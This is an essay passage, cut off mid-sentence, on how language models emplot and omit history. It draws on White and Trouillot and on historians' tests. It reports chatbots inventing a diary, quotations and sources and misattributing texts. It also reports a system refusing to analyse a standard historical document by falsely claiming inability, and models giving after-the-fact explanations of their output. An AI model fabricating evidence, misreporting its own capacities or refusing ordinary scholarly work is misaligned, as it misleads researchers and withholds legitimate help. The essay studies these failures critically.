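# How large language models tell history: selection, omission and the dominance of frequent accounts

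## What emplotment is and how a language model comes to write history

Emplotment is the arranging of chosen events into a recognisable kind of story, which gives them a beginning, an end and a meaning. The American historian Hayden White used the word for what historians do when they turn their findings into a narrative. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and can therefore write an answer to almost any question, including questions about the past. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by over a hundred independent experts, appeared. A model's answer to a historical question is usually a few paragraphs of connected prose, with an opening and some sort of conclusion. It is in effect a very short history, so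 it leaves out nearly everything that happened.

### Chronicle, story and plot

White (1973), in *Metahistory*, begins by distinguishing a chronicle from a story. A chronicle lists events in the order they happened. It begins when the chronicler starts recording and could in principle go on forever. A story has a real beginning and end because the historian makes some events start a process, others carry it forward and others end it. In White's example, a king's death can begin one story, end another and be a transition in a third, while in a chronicle it is just an entry. To make a story, the historian includes some events and leaves out others, and stresses some and plays down others.

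A reader who has followed a story to its end may still ask what it all adds up to. Emplotment answers by making the story one of a familiar kind. White took four kinds from the literary critic Northrop Frye:

- Romance is the drama of a hero who overcomes the world, of good triumphing over evil.
- Comedy ends in reconciliation, at least for a time, and society comes out of the conflict healthier than it went in.
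- Tragedy ends in a fall, from which the onlookers learn the limits within which people have to live.
- Satire treats all such hopes ironically, since in satire people remain captives of the world and never become its masters.

White matched each plot to a famous nineteenth-century historian: romance to Michelet, comedy to Ranke, tragedy to Tocqueville and satire to Burckhardt. He allowed that other plots, such as epic, might exist, and that a long history may hold smaller stories of several kinds inside one overall plot.

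A small example shows the mechanism. Here is a chronicle of an invented river town called Varn:

- 1902: The river floods the lower town and forty people drown.
- 1904: The council borrows heavily and starts to build a dam.
- 1907: Police shoot dead three labourers on strike at the dam.
- 1919: The dam holds back a higher flood than that of 1902.
- 1923: The council defaults on its loan and closes the hospital.

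As a tragedy, the story might go like this. After the flood of 1902 drowned forty people, the council of Varn resolved to master the river, whatever it took. It borrowed more than the town could repay. When the men building the dam went on strike, police shot three of them dead. In 1923 the money ran out, and the town, which had set out to save lives, closed its hospital.

The story can also be told as a romance. The flood of 1902 drowned forty people and might have destroyed Varn. Instead, the town risked everything it had on a dam. In 1919 the river rose even higher, and the dam held. Four years later Varn lost its credit and its hospital, but it had overcome the river.

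The tragedy leaves out 1919, the only evidence that the dam worked, while the romance leaves out 1907 and with it the three dead labourers. Neither version contains a wrong date or a made-up event, so anyone checking the dated facts one at a time would pass both. They differ in which year is missing, how much weight they put on 1923, and a few phrases, such as "whatever the price", that the chronicle doesn't support.

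White concluded from cases like this that events do not dictate their plot, and that the best grounds for preferring one way of telling them to another are ultimately aesthetic or moral. In a later essay, White argued that historians tend to give events a plot and a firm ending because they want the events to carry a moral meaning.

Many historians thought this went too far. *Narrativity and Historical Writing*, by Lorenz, Berger and Brauch, collects the replies. Historians, unlike novelists, write about a subject others can also study, using evidence others can in principle inspect, and they expect their colleagues to yield to a better argument. *Stories About History* (2002) accepts White's view that history is unavoidably interpretive but rejects the more relativistic conclusions. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that a writer who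 described a wartime massacre and fabricated the documents to support it would have produced a fake rather than fiction.

The Varn example suggests that a weaker version of White's claim survives, in which the evidence rules out some plots but leaves the writer free to choose among several others. A comedy in which the council and the strikers make peace would need a settlement, and the writer would have to invent one because the chronicle records none. Most of White's critics could accept this weaker claim. Their safeguard, though, depends on somebody being able to point out the missing year, and a person who has read only one account of Varn and never seen the chronicle can't do that.

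### Where silence enters

Varn's list is complete because it is invented. Real chronicles have gaps, and Trouillot studied how those gaps arise. Trouillot named four moments at which silence enters the production of history: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives (which Trouillot also called fact retrieval), and the making of history "in the final instance", when people decide in retrospect what was significant. *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition* (2022) frames the first three as questions about who decides what to record and in which words, which records the archive admits, and which of those the historian then uses.

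Trouillot's own example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, who is almost forgotten, while a palace of the same name is remembered. He was born in Africa, probably in the Congo, and was a slave before he became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. This rising of 1791 ended slavery in the French colony of Saint-Domingue and led to Haiti's independence in 1804. In 1802 he fought both the French and the black generals who had gone over to them. One of those generals, Henry Christophe, later killed him, became king in the north of the country and named his favourite palace Sans Souci.

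There is little about Colonel Sans Souci in the records of his time, in later histories or at the palace that shares his name. A French official captured by the rebels spent a night in his camp in 1791 and wrote little more about him than that he was "a very bad lot". In their surviving letters, French commanders treat him as a military problem. General Leclerc told Napoleon that the French had lost 400 men in a single day's offensive against him. Historians of the war often mention his death, but seldom in detail. The palace became one of the country's most revered monuments, but Trouillot found that few guides there volunteer that Sans Souci was also a man, or that the palace's builder killed him.

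The thin evidence for the colonel's story was already in the records Trouillot studied, and he only had to reposition it. So a fact can be recorded in sources and kept in archives, yet still be left out when someone writes the narrative. Western historians' neglect of the Haitian Revolution as a whole was a different kind of silence. Trouillot offered no new facts about it, "not even neglected ones", because the trouble was how little importance people had given to facts they already had. More documents also don't automatically mean less silence. Sources and narratives about Columbus were both abundant, and the silences arose from rival attempts to claim him.

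Archivists have since adopted the idea as "archival silence", the absence of people or events from the surviving record because of who wrote, kept, catalogued and scanned it. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *archival silence* notes that Trouillot never used that exact term, and that for Trouillot silence was something people do, as a silencer silences a gun. Trouillot also warned against reading the four moments as a chronological sequence. They are conceptual tools that overlap and influence each other, and their main use is to show why different silences need different remedies.

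### How a language model produces a historical answer

A model's answer also results from a series of stages, and something can be lost at each one. Trouillot's scheme helps identify where this can happen, although it fits some stages much better than others.

Developers begin with a training corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them to remove duplicates, reduce harmful content and improve the balance of topics and sources. This resembles the making of archives, and it carries over every silence from the making of sources, because a text corpus cannot contain what nobody wrote down or digitised. But an archivist usually keeps a record as evidence of something, whereas a web crawler, the program that collects pages automatically,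 takes what it can reach. A filter for violent content might discard a description of a massacre for reasons unrelated to history. The corpus also differs from an archive because, alongside records from the time, it holds encyclopaedia entries, school textbooks and newspaper articles for anniversaries. These are finished narratives that already have plots, so Trouillot's later moments have shaped the corpus before training starts.

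In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The usual penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −log *p*, which is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and very large when it is near 0.

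Suppose that the corpus holds 1,000 passages beginning "Varn is remembered for its", of which 900 continue with "dam" and 100 with "strike". The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "dam" a probability of 0.9 and "strike" 0.1, which are their shares of the corpus. A real model uses much more context than five words and never reaches the minimum exactly, but pretraining still pushes it toward what writers usually wrote next. The truth and importance of a claim influence this training only so far as they affect what people write.

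Pretraining has no good counterpart in Trouillot. The nearest is the making of archives, since pretraining fixes much of what later answers can draw on. But an archive keeps its documents whole, so a researcher can still read one that nobody has looked at for a century. A model's weights blend what it learned from a great many passages, and users for the most part cannot retrieve the original passages or find out which ones lie behind an answer.

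Pretraining produces a text predictor, which might continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are rewarded or penalized, often according to the preferences of human raters. This stage can influence how long an answer about the past is, how cautious it sounds and whether it ends on a lesson. It partly resembles the giving of significance in retrospect, because people in the present are judging accounts of the past by present standards. But raters mostly judge answers about other things, and may never see one about Varn, while the process Trouillot had in mind runs through public celebrations, schoolbooks and films, and can take generations.

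The model answers a question by sampling. It computes probabilities for the next word, and the software draws one word according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely words a better chance of being drawn. Each word becomes part of the context for the next, so early words influence later ones. An answer that opens with Varn's victory over the river is unlikely to end with the hospital. Newer "reasoning systems" first write out intermediate steps, but they produce those steps in the same way.

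Sampling produces the account of the past, so it is the step closest to Trouillot's making of narratives, though no one has surveyed the facts and set some aside. The shooting of 1907 may be missing from an answer only because none of the sampled words happened to lead to it, and asking the same question again may bring it back. Because a model's omissions can vary from one answer to the next, unlike those in a historian's book, a single answer is weak evidence of what the model tends to leave out.

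In many systems, software retrieves documents that seem relevant and gives them to the model before it answers. Chat assistants do this with web pages. Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, describes tools that do it with the indexes of major archives, so that users can ask about the holdings in ordinary language. This resembles Trouillot's "fact retrieval" in that a few items out of many become the material for an account. But search software cannot fetch documents that no archive kept, and it ranks those it has by how well they match the question. A user who asks about the engineering of the dam will probably not receive the coroner's report on three labourers, whereas a historian who came across that report by accident might have changed the subject of the book.

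The stages can also form a loop, because people publish model-written text online and later crawls may collect it as source material.

### Four claims to keep apart

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, argues that because models reflect the biases in their training data, they may overlook marginalised voices or reinforce dominant narratives. This is the usual criticism of models as historians. It is plausible, but it combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

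The claim of selection is that some events and people appear in a model's answers much more often than others. Researchers can test this by asking many questions repeatedly and counting how often each event or person appears. Selection is not a fault in itself, since every history includes some events and people and leaves out others.

Omission is a stronger charge. It means that the answer lacks something an adequate account of its subject needs. Counting answers cannot settle this, because the standard has to come from outside the model, for instance from a list that historians have drawn up. The shooting of 1907 belongs in any history of Varn's dam, but perhaps not in a history of the region's hospitals. It also matters whether the model can produce the missing fact when a user asks about it by name. If it can, the fact is in roughly the same position as Colonel Sans Souci, who is in the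 record but left out of the story.

Amplification means that a model gives a frequent account a larger share of its answers than the account has in the corpus. If 90 per cent of the passages about Varn mention the dam and 90 per cent of the answers do too, the model has only inherited the corpus's imbalance. If 99 per cent of the answers mention it, the model has amplified the imbalance, which a low temperature alone can cause. A better-balanced corpus would correct the inherited part, but the amplified part might remain until developers changed the training or the sampling. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the corpus, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent. For many commercial models, outsiders can therefore measure an account's share of the answers but only guess at its share of the corpus.

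An answer that matched the corpus exactly could still be unfair. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) warns that generative AI can never be representative and that not all training data is equivalent. Counting documents gives a copied encyclopaedia paragraph the same weight as the only surviving testimony of a striker.

Plot is the kind of story an answer makes from the events it includes. A model could mention all five events at Varn and still tell a romance every time, by ending on the flood that the dam held back and mentioning the shooting only in a subordinate clause. Historians disagree about whether a program can emplot events in White's sense, and Kansteiner (2022), in *Digital Doping for Historians*, argued that academic history would require human agency for the time being. Either way, the reader gets a story with an ending. To test for plot, researchers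 have to compare where answers begin and end, who gets credit or blame, and which events are presented as turning points.

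## Historians' arguments and the cases behind them

Historians who criticise language models usually argue from cases. They ask a chatbot about something they know well and notice what is wrong or missing in the answer. Historians who welcome the models also argue from cases, so the strength of both groups' arguments depends largely on how much one case can prove.

### A diary, a testimony and a forest

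Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, has for some years taught from one paragraph of a wartime diary by a 16-year-old girl, Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019. Sand translated the paragraph, which is not available online. The entry dates from 20 August 1944, more than a month after American forces took the Pacific island of Saipan. Setsuko was going to school and working in an aircraft factory in the Japanese countryside. She had read in the newspaper about the Japanese civilians who killed themselves in the last days of the battle, a story that an American reporter had broken and Japanese papers had exaggerated. She ended by hoping to be no weaker than the women who had died. Two years later she was a nanny for an American family in occupied Tokyo.

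Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, describes asking Google's Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek what Setsuko S. said in her diary about Saipan. An odd misquotation in a student's paper in the spring of 2026 had made Sand wonder whether a model had acquired the translation.

Gemini Pro answered that she was a typist for a company on the island. Her diary supposedly opened with the words "Now begins our cave life", described the horizon filling with American ships, and moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". The sentence about the cave comes from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular online accounts of the battle often quote. ChatGPT supplied several lines of direct quotation, all false, and called the diary one of the most frequently cited. When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for sources, they invented more material.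 DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no public record of such a diary.

Sand's question did not mention a battle. A Japanese woman writing about Saipan could have been a post-war honeymooner, or a resident during the quieter decades of Japanese colonial rule. Sand thinks the chatbots placed her in the fighting because most English-language writing that connects Saipan with Japan is about the battle, and calls this the "lowest common denominator problem". The invented diary also tells a story of lost illusions, a familiar plot for a war memoir. In the real entry, by contrast, a girl far from the fighting reads about it and resolves to be more patriotic.

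An article on the history site Bunk describes something similar with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When the writer asked for a sample diary entry by an eighteenth-century fur trader, the model produced long reflections on the lonely wilderness under "a veil of mist and melancholy", which sounded nothing like real traders. Nobody was misled, because the writer had asked for an invention, but in both cases a model with no document to work from followed the conventions of a genre.

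A model may also omit material when it is given the whole source. In research published in 2025, the historian Jan Burzlaff of Cornell University gave ChatGPT five testimonies that Holocaust survivors had recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995. One was by Luisa D., who fled into the Polish forests in 1942, when she was seven. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* reports that ChatGPT's summary left out how her mother, during a time of extreme thirst, cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on Luisa's lips.

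ChatGPT did better with the facts of the other testimonies than with their meaning. Samuel W. recalled taking 25 lashes in a concentration camp without a groan, after which a German officer praised him. Burzlaff thought the model could handle these facts but missed how strange it was for a man to remember, decades later and without visible emotion, being praised by the people who were beating him. Jacobo B. had hidden a ring under his tongue, knowing that discovery meant death, and his account jumped between Kraków, the forests and the Austrian Alps. ChatGPT sorted accounts like these into themes such as "childhood in hiding" and "wartime trauma", and Burzlaff's students praised how efficiently it did so.

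A summary has to drop almost everything, so one missing detail is not necessarily a fault. Burzlaff objects to which details are dropped. A heading like "wartime trauma" keeps what many testimonies share but loses what is particular to one, such as Luisa D.'s cut finger. This is a reasonable objection to using such summaries as history. Showing that the model does worse than people, however, would require comparing its summaries with human ones of the same length, and a cataloguer limited to a paragraph might well leave out the finger too.

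In June 2025 Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, asked four leading models to explain effective forest management, a deliberately uncontroversial subject. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) reports that all four gave detailed, well-organised answers and that none mentioned Indigenous forest management, although mainstream environmental scholarship documents it extensively. A newer model also omitted it in March 2026. When Waddington asked about the gap, each system produced an apology and the missing material but did not explain the omission. One responded that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework", but only after a second challenge.

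The models had evidently learned about Indigenous forestry. A user who knew enough to ask could get it, and a user who did not know would have seen a complete-looking answer. Waddington calls this structural absence, and names three other types of failure after documented sessions with seven assistants:

- Governed suppression is a refusal presented as an inability. One platform, given a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting about Hitler's war plans that undergraduates have studied for decades, replied that it was a language model and lacked the capacity to help. Another time a system began reading a record of Hitler's 1939 conference with his commanders, identified its title and date, and then stopped and claimed that it could not process the document.
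- Representational distortion is a wrong account of something the system has in front of it. One system, describing an antisemitic German election poster, mistook its hostile caricatures of Jewish politicians for idealised "Aryans", and so missed the whole point of the poster.
- Epistemic instability means that answers shift or rest on nothing. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a book by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932, and built a plausible historical context around the false attribution.

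Some of these labels involve a guess about causes. A missing tool or a failed download could also have caused the reply about the Hossbach Memorandum. The 1939 document is better evidence of a filter, because the system had already read part of it when it stopped.

ChatGPT's answers to Waddington about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, changed between sessions. In the first session, it named the publisher as the author but also cited a mention of the book in Goebbels' diary, which Waddington confirmed was real. In a later session it denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned the book. In a third it offered a link to a supposed scholarly resource that turned out to be a neo-Nazi edition. Waddington caught these failures by already knowing the material, and observes that the people best able to spot them need the tool least.

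### How far a single case reaches

Sand's test is enough to refute the claim that leading chatbots reliably recognise when they have no knowledge of a document. But it provides little evidence of how often they fail, because each chatbot got the opening question once. Even a model that invented a diary in only one answer out of five would have had a one in five chance of doing so in the test. Sand was also careful not to draw a general conclusion from DeepSeek's better answer.

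Waddington's forestry test is a little stronger because all four models left out Indigenous forestry. Suppose each model answered once, and each omits the subject in a fraction *p* of its answers. If the answers are independent, the chance that all four omit it is *p*⁴, which is about 6 per cent when *p* is 0.5 and 41 per cent when *p* is 0.8. Four omissions out of four therefore suggest that the omission is common, but four answers are too few to reliably tell whether a model omits the subject four times in five or always. The models also probably learned from many of the same web pages, so their answers may be less independent than the calculation assumes.

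Historians are also more likely to write about a session that surprised them than about one that went as expected. Collections of failures or successes therefore make those outcomes look more frequent than they are.

Causes are harder still to establish, although the cases rule out some explanations. A gap in the training corpus cannot explain why ChatGPT dropped Luisa D.'s mother, because the testimony was in the conversation. It cannot explain the forestry answers either, since the models supplied the material on request. Setsuko's diary probably was missing from every corpus, but DeepSeek lacked it too and did not make one up, so something besides the missing text must have led the other two models to invent one. Post-training is a likely candidate, because it affects whether an assistant admits ignorance. Sand suspects that companies design models to put plausible and attractive answers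 ahead of true ones to keep users hooked. The test is compatible with that explanation, but also with others.

Waddington prefers the broader explanation that training data is an archive, shaped by mostly Western and English-speaking decisions about what was worth recording and digitising, and that models reproduce its gaps. This fits the case of Setsuko's diary better than that of Indigenous forestry. If mainstream scholarship documents Indigenous forestry extensively, some of that scholarship is presumably in the training data. The models may have inherited an imbalance, if general introductions to forest management rarely mention Indigenous forestry, or amplified one, if they mention it fairly often. Nobody can tell which from the models' answers alone.

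The models' explanations of their output are not much help. Waddington found that ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier in 1940 but agreed to draw one in 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Its stated reason was that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. The remark about a Western forestry framework may be true, but it came after Waddington had twice pointed out what was missing, and a model could produce it by rewording the complaint.

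Cases can also become outdated. The historian Cameron Blevins recalls in *Generative AI and History in 2025* that at the end of 2024 models were extremely poor at finding credible sources and often returned links to sources that did not exist. Within a year, "Deep Research" features that browse the web before writing a report had changed this. A complaint from 2024 about made-up references therefore describes systems that few people still use. Other problems have lasted longer. The forestry omission recurred in March 2026, and the case of the false diary is from that spring.

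### Theories of a probable past

In 2022, when GPT-3 was the usual example of a language model, the memory scholar Wulf Kansteiner argued that academic history still needed people for two reasons. He thought the models could not reliably tell the truth or follow a piece of information through layers of texts, and that they could not reflect on the ethics of what they wrote. Better software could overcome the first limitation, but it might not answer the second, which is closer to Burzlaff's objection.

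Smit, Smits and Merrill (2024), in *Stochastic Remembering and Distributed Mnemonic Agency*, proposed the term "stochastic remembering" for the way people and chatbots together recall a past made of probabilities ("stochastic" means governed partly by chance). To examine how ChatGPT shapes what people remember of twentieth-century activists, they used step-by-step prompting and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. The experiment suggested to them that hegemonic memory, the versions of the past that already dominate a society, influences the data on which chatbots train. The experiment was exploratory, and they inferred what was in the training data from what ChatGPT wrote. As with Waddington's forests, it therefore remains unclear how much of the dominance was in the data and how much the model added.

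They also claim that remembering happens between the user and the system, as each prompts the other. In Waddington's forestry sessions, for example, Indigenous management entered the conversation because a historian pushed for it, and both the historian and the system shaped the final account. This complicates testing, because a researcher who asks a leading question is partly measuring the effect of the question.

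Andrew Hoskins, another scholar of memory, sees a sharper break, because generative AI produces a past that nobody experienced and so nobody ever remembered. This differs from ordinary forgetting, which loses something a person once knew. Setsuko the typist fits this description, since no such woman watched American ships from Saipan. But the words about cave life came from a real diary, possibly by a soldier who was there. Real words detached from their author and placed in a false memory may be worse for a historian than pure invention, because a search for the phrase will find it.

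The political theorist Carl Öhman thinks that Hoskins and others overemphasize the contrast between people and machines. In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, Öhman (2025) argues that data are traces of things that have happened, and are therefore what remains of the past. A model blends an immense quantity of these traces and makes them interactive, so its users are in effect talking to a collective of ancestors who have gained the power to act in the present. Öhman compares the system to a dish, which is made of its ingredients and does not merely reflect them. He fears the past's growing dominance over the present, whereas writers on AI and memory usually fear that machines, or powerful groups using them, will control how people see the past. He applies this idea to courts that rely on systems trained on old data.

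Öhman's picture helps to explain why old and well-worn plots keep returning, and Öhman does not claim that a model's account of the past is accurate or complete. But the collective represents people very unevenly. It excludes Setsuko and the many people who left no writing, while a popular author whose work appears on thousands of websites counts many times over. The picture also gives little weight to the influence of living people. If a company's filter stopped the analysis of Hitler's conference, people working today made that decision. Developers choose which traces to keep, how heavily to weight them and which answers to reward, so answers that seem to come from the ancestors partly reflect the developers' choices.

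### Whether a machine can emplot

White treated emplotment as something historians do, and several critics hold that a language model cannot do it. They argue, roughly, that to emplot events is to decide what they mean, and that only someone who could have reasons can make such a decision. In their account, a model draws its next words from a probability distribution and has no view of the war, the victims or the reader, so it can imitate the form of a historical narrative but cannot write one.

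Burzlaff argues that models "summarize but do not listen, reproduce but do not interpret". The historian Jason Heppler's *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025) lists seven statements, the first of which is that generative AI cannot understand context. Burzlaff's advice to historians includes putting interpretation before description and writing as a person instead of responding to prompts. He also writes that if a machine can do a piece of historical writing, the writing was never historical enough. This may be useful advice, but it is a circular argument about machines, since any history that a machine wrote well would stop counting as history.

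The obvious reply is that the reader gets a plot anyway. Gemini's diary begins in duty, turns when the ships appear and ends in disillusionment. A reader who believed it would form the same view of what the war did to Japanese civilians whether or not an author had intended the plot. Most folk tales also have plots that nobody planned. They took shape as many tellers repeated some parts and dropped others. A text produced from millions of earlier texts could acquire a plot in a similar way.

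Separating the act of emplotting from the plot on the page resolves much of the disagreement. The critics have a good case that no one performed the act when Gemini wrote about Setsuko. But the text still has a plot, which researchers can study as they would the plot of an anonymous chronicle. Studying the plot is enough to answer most questions about accuracy and about what readers come to believe.

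It is not enough for questions of responsibility. A historian who tells the building of a dam as a romance can explain why, and colleagues can compare the explanation with notes, drafts and the evidence left out. The historian's reasons may be self-serving, but they have some connection with the choices. A model's reasons are just more generated text, as the example of the German soldier of 1940 shows. So there is no one who could defend the plot. The nearest substitutes are the developers, the people who wrote the corpus texts and the user who chose the question, but none of them chose this plot for these events.

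The Canadian historian Mark Humphries takes a more practical view. In *Where Do Stochastic Parrots Go When They Die?*, Humphries writes that if a model with suitable tools reliably does useful things that only people could do before, whether it really understands is more a philosophical question than a practical one. Humphries appeals to Alan Turing's argument that, without a definition of intelligence, what matters is whether anyone can tell a machine's output from a person's. This approach works well for tasks with a result that can be checked, such as counting entries in a database, but badly for the diary, because the false version looked like a real one.

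### The case for optimism

Many critics use these systems themselves. Waddington has used them to build archival databases in days instead of months, and learned of some Japanese foreign ministry records from a model's output. Waddington also believes students should use models to practise the skills that models threaten, and runs a nine-week seminar strand at Leeds in which students compare model outputs with the scholarship and watch a model invent a source analysis.

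The historian Nils Gilman makes a bolder argument by analogy in *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future*. In 1995 Gilman was starting a dissertation on modernisation theory, a body of post-war thought about how poor countries develop, and planned to spend a year or more reading fifty years of a couple of dozen journals. Then JSTOR, a searchable archive of academic journals, began to appear online. Searches for "modernization" found the word far more often in sociology and political science than in economics, where one would have expected the debate to be because the theory's most famous champion, Walt Rostow, was an economist. The discovery took days, and Gilman spent the months saved on reading that led to the thesis of the eventual book.

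Gilman admits that skipping the rest of the journals meant losing context and lucky finds, but thinks the gain was much larger, and expects the same with language models. Most letters, ledgers and diaries exist only on paper, so Gilman argues that historians will be needed more than ever to find them and recognise their importance. Once the material is digital, a model can look for patterns across thousands of documents and draft a first hypothesis, which the historian then tests and rewrites. Gilman's example is the correspondence of a dozen figures from the Harlem Renaissance, which a person might need ten years to read.

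The analogy is weak in one respect. JSTOR gave Gilman the articles themselves, so reading them would have exposed a misleading search result, but a model's summary can take the place of the documents. Burzlaff did roughly what Gilman recommends, on a small scale, and could see that the cut finger was missing because five testimonies are few enough to read. No one will notice which Harlem letters the summary ignored if there isn't time to read them.

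Humphries's work suggests that part of this problem can be avoided by making the model count and search instead of recalling or summarising. Humphries and a colleague, David Monod, transcribed about 600 issues of the magazine *Variety* and some 9,000 pages of theatre managers' reports, and extracted about 150,000 records, chiefly reviews of vaudeville acts from 1905 to 1925. This took a few days, whereas an earlier project had needed several years and a team of graduate students for a tenth of the same material. They then connected the database to an agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out a series of actions.

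Humphries says that without such tools, a model that tries to chart so much data directly is almost always badly wrong. The agent instead wrote a program to count the dance acts in each year, so its chart matched the database, and it could link its examples back to the original records. Such quick searches also affect which questions historians ask. For an earlier book on shell shock, Humphries had a sample of around 400 soldiers and could not spare a week to investigate a trend that might end up as a footnote. Searches like that now take seconds, which should in principle help historians study the neglected parts of a record. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a dance act, and Humphries says that historians should slow down when defining data and deciding what counts as evidence.

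The most striking case on the optimists' side concerns a sketchbook by an anonymous artist, which Yale University's Beinecke Library bought from a dealer in 2020. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours, and records a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Humphries came across it in the library's catalogue in 2022 and spent many hours trying to identify the artist. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes giving the task, which seemed impossible, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. With minimal prompting, the model produced a name in 22 minutes.

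Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes the steps. The model first found a clue in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. In his entry for 6 June 1808, Frobisher mentioned that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, was leaving for the interior. This fitted the sketchbook, which includes a view of the Chaudière Falls, at present-day Ottawa, dated 8 June. The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul that referred to a diary of Chabot's journey. The model recommended consulting the diary, copies of which were on microfilm at Cleveland State University.

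Humphries ordered reproductions. The handwriting resembled that of the captions in the sketchbook, and the dates and places matched. On 18 June, Chabot recorded arriving at Fort St. Joseph, wrote "I made a sketch", and described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook. The diary, about 162 pages on life in early nineteenth-century Canada, may matter more to historians of the fur trade than the drawings do.

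Going from a drawing to a trader's diary, then to a thesis footnote and a reel of microfilm, meant following information through layers of texts, which refutes one of Kansteiner's reasons. It also counts against the idea that models can only repeat what is popular. Reboul was writing about refugees from the French Revolution, and Humphries thinks fur-trade historians would never have read the thesis (Сизов, 2026, *Остання модель OpenAI розкрила історичну таємницю*, citing an interview with TechCrunch).

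Humphries, not the model, chose the question, ordered the copies and judged the match. Humphries's other questions about the fur trade yielded only tentative guesses, so the sketchbook is the best result from a larger set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, after about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary that settled the matter. Humphries told Business Insider that people could have done the same research, although they would have had to check each of the hundreds of names in the sources. According to a Chinese report of that interview, 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), Humphries is more ambivalent about the technology than people imagine and does not use it for writing.

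Humphries calls the sketchbook a narrow example but representative of historical research as a whole. It represents the detective part of that research very well, since a diary could confirm who drew the pictures. But historians also interpret the past, and no document could confirm in the same way whether the fur trade was a romance or a tragedy.

The question also greatly reduced the influence of popularity, because a candidate had to have been on the right river in the right week, regardless of fame. An open request for an account of the fur trade has no such requirement, so nothing in it steers the answer away from the most familiar version.

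Chabot had other advantages. He was a viscount whose departure a prominent merchant thought worth noting, his diary survived in an archive, and a scholar had mentioned it in a thesis the model could find. Setsuko's diary also survived, but in a private edition that nobody had put online.

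## Counts of what archives, scans and training data contain

Most surviving documents are in roughly the same position as Setsuko's diary. The US National Archives holds an estimated 12.2 billion pages of textual records and had put scans of 3.78 per cent of them online by April 2026, according to its *Record Group Explorer*. No model can have been trained on the rest, except for pages that someone else has published.

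Researchers can also count what remains at several other stages between an event and a training corpus. These counts are the main evidence on inherited imbalance because they describe the text a model learns from rather than the answers it gives. Some stages have a precise figure for one country or library, while others have hardly any figures.

### Survival and cataloguing

Survival is the hardest stage to measure, because a lost document rarely leaves a record of itself. Victorian newspapers are a partial exception. From 1846 Charles Mitchell published a directory of the British press for advertisers and publishers, so historians can learn that a paper existed without finding a copy. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) very rarely came across a title that was in the directories but not in the British Library's catalogue, or the reverse, though they did not compare the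 two systematically. Few of the titles Mitchell listed seem to have vanished completely. But Mitchell left out several suffragette papers, and nobody compiled a directory of private letters or diaries.

Someone has to describe a surviving document before others can find it. The Library of Congress adds about 10,000 items a day and has about 3,200 staff, only a fraction of them cataloguers (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*). Archives cope by describing records in bulk. In 2016 the head of the US National Archives announced that its online catalogue described 95 per cent of the holdings at "series level" (Price, 2016, *Milestones*). A series is a group of records kept together, so one entry can cover thousands of pages without mentioning most of the people in them.

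A catalogue entry may also be written as a story. Havens and colleagues quote a Scottish archive's description of Dr Susan Binnie Anderson (1898–1975), who, as a young married woman with two small children, "found it difficult to keep her medical career going". She tried twice to return to medicine full-time, "but this just wasn't to be". The entry gives no reason for the difficulty and doesn't mention whether her husband had the same trouble, so her working life reads as a misfortune without a cause. When a catalogue is online and the papers it describes are not, a web crawler can collect the cataloguer's version but not the evidence for it.

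### Which documents people scan

The US figure of 3.78 per cent is an estimate, because the archive calculates its total number of pages by assuming 2,500 pages per cubic foot of records. Another National Archives page, also from April 2026, gives 500 million digitised pages and 13.5 billion pieces of paper, which is almost the same share. The National Archives' *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets a target of 750 million pages online by 2030, or about 6 per cent of the present holdings.

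The holdings are growing too. In 2024 the archive took in 88,498 cubic feet of non-digital records, or about 220 million pages if all of it were paper. The plan adds 60 to 70 million scanned pages a year. The scanned share can therefore rise slowly even while the number of unscanned pages grows by more than the number scanned.

A small share would not matter much if it were a random sample. Beelen and colleagues tested this for the British press by linking Mitchell's directories, which record each paper's price and declared politics, to the roughly 1,600 titles then in the British Newspaper Archive, a commercial database built on the British Library's collection. They estimate that by 2021 the digitisers had reached around 20 per cent of the newspaper titles once printed in Britain. The sample is skewed in several ways:

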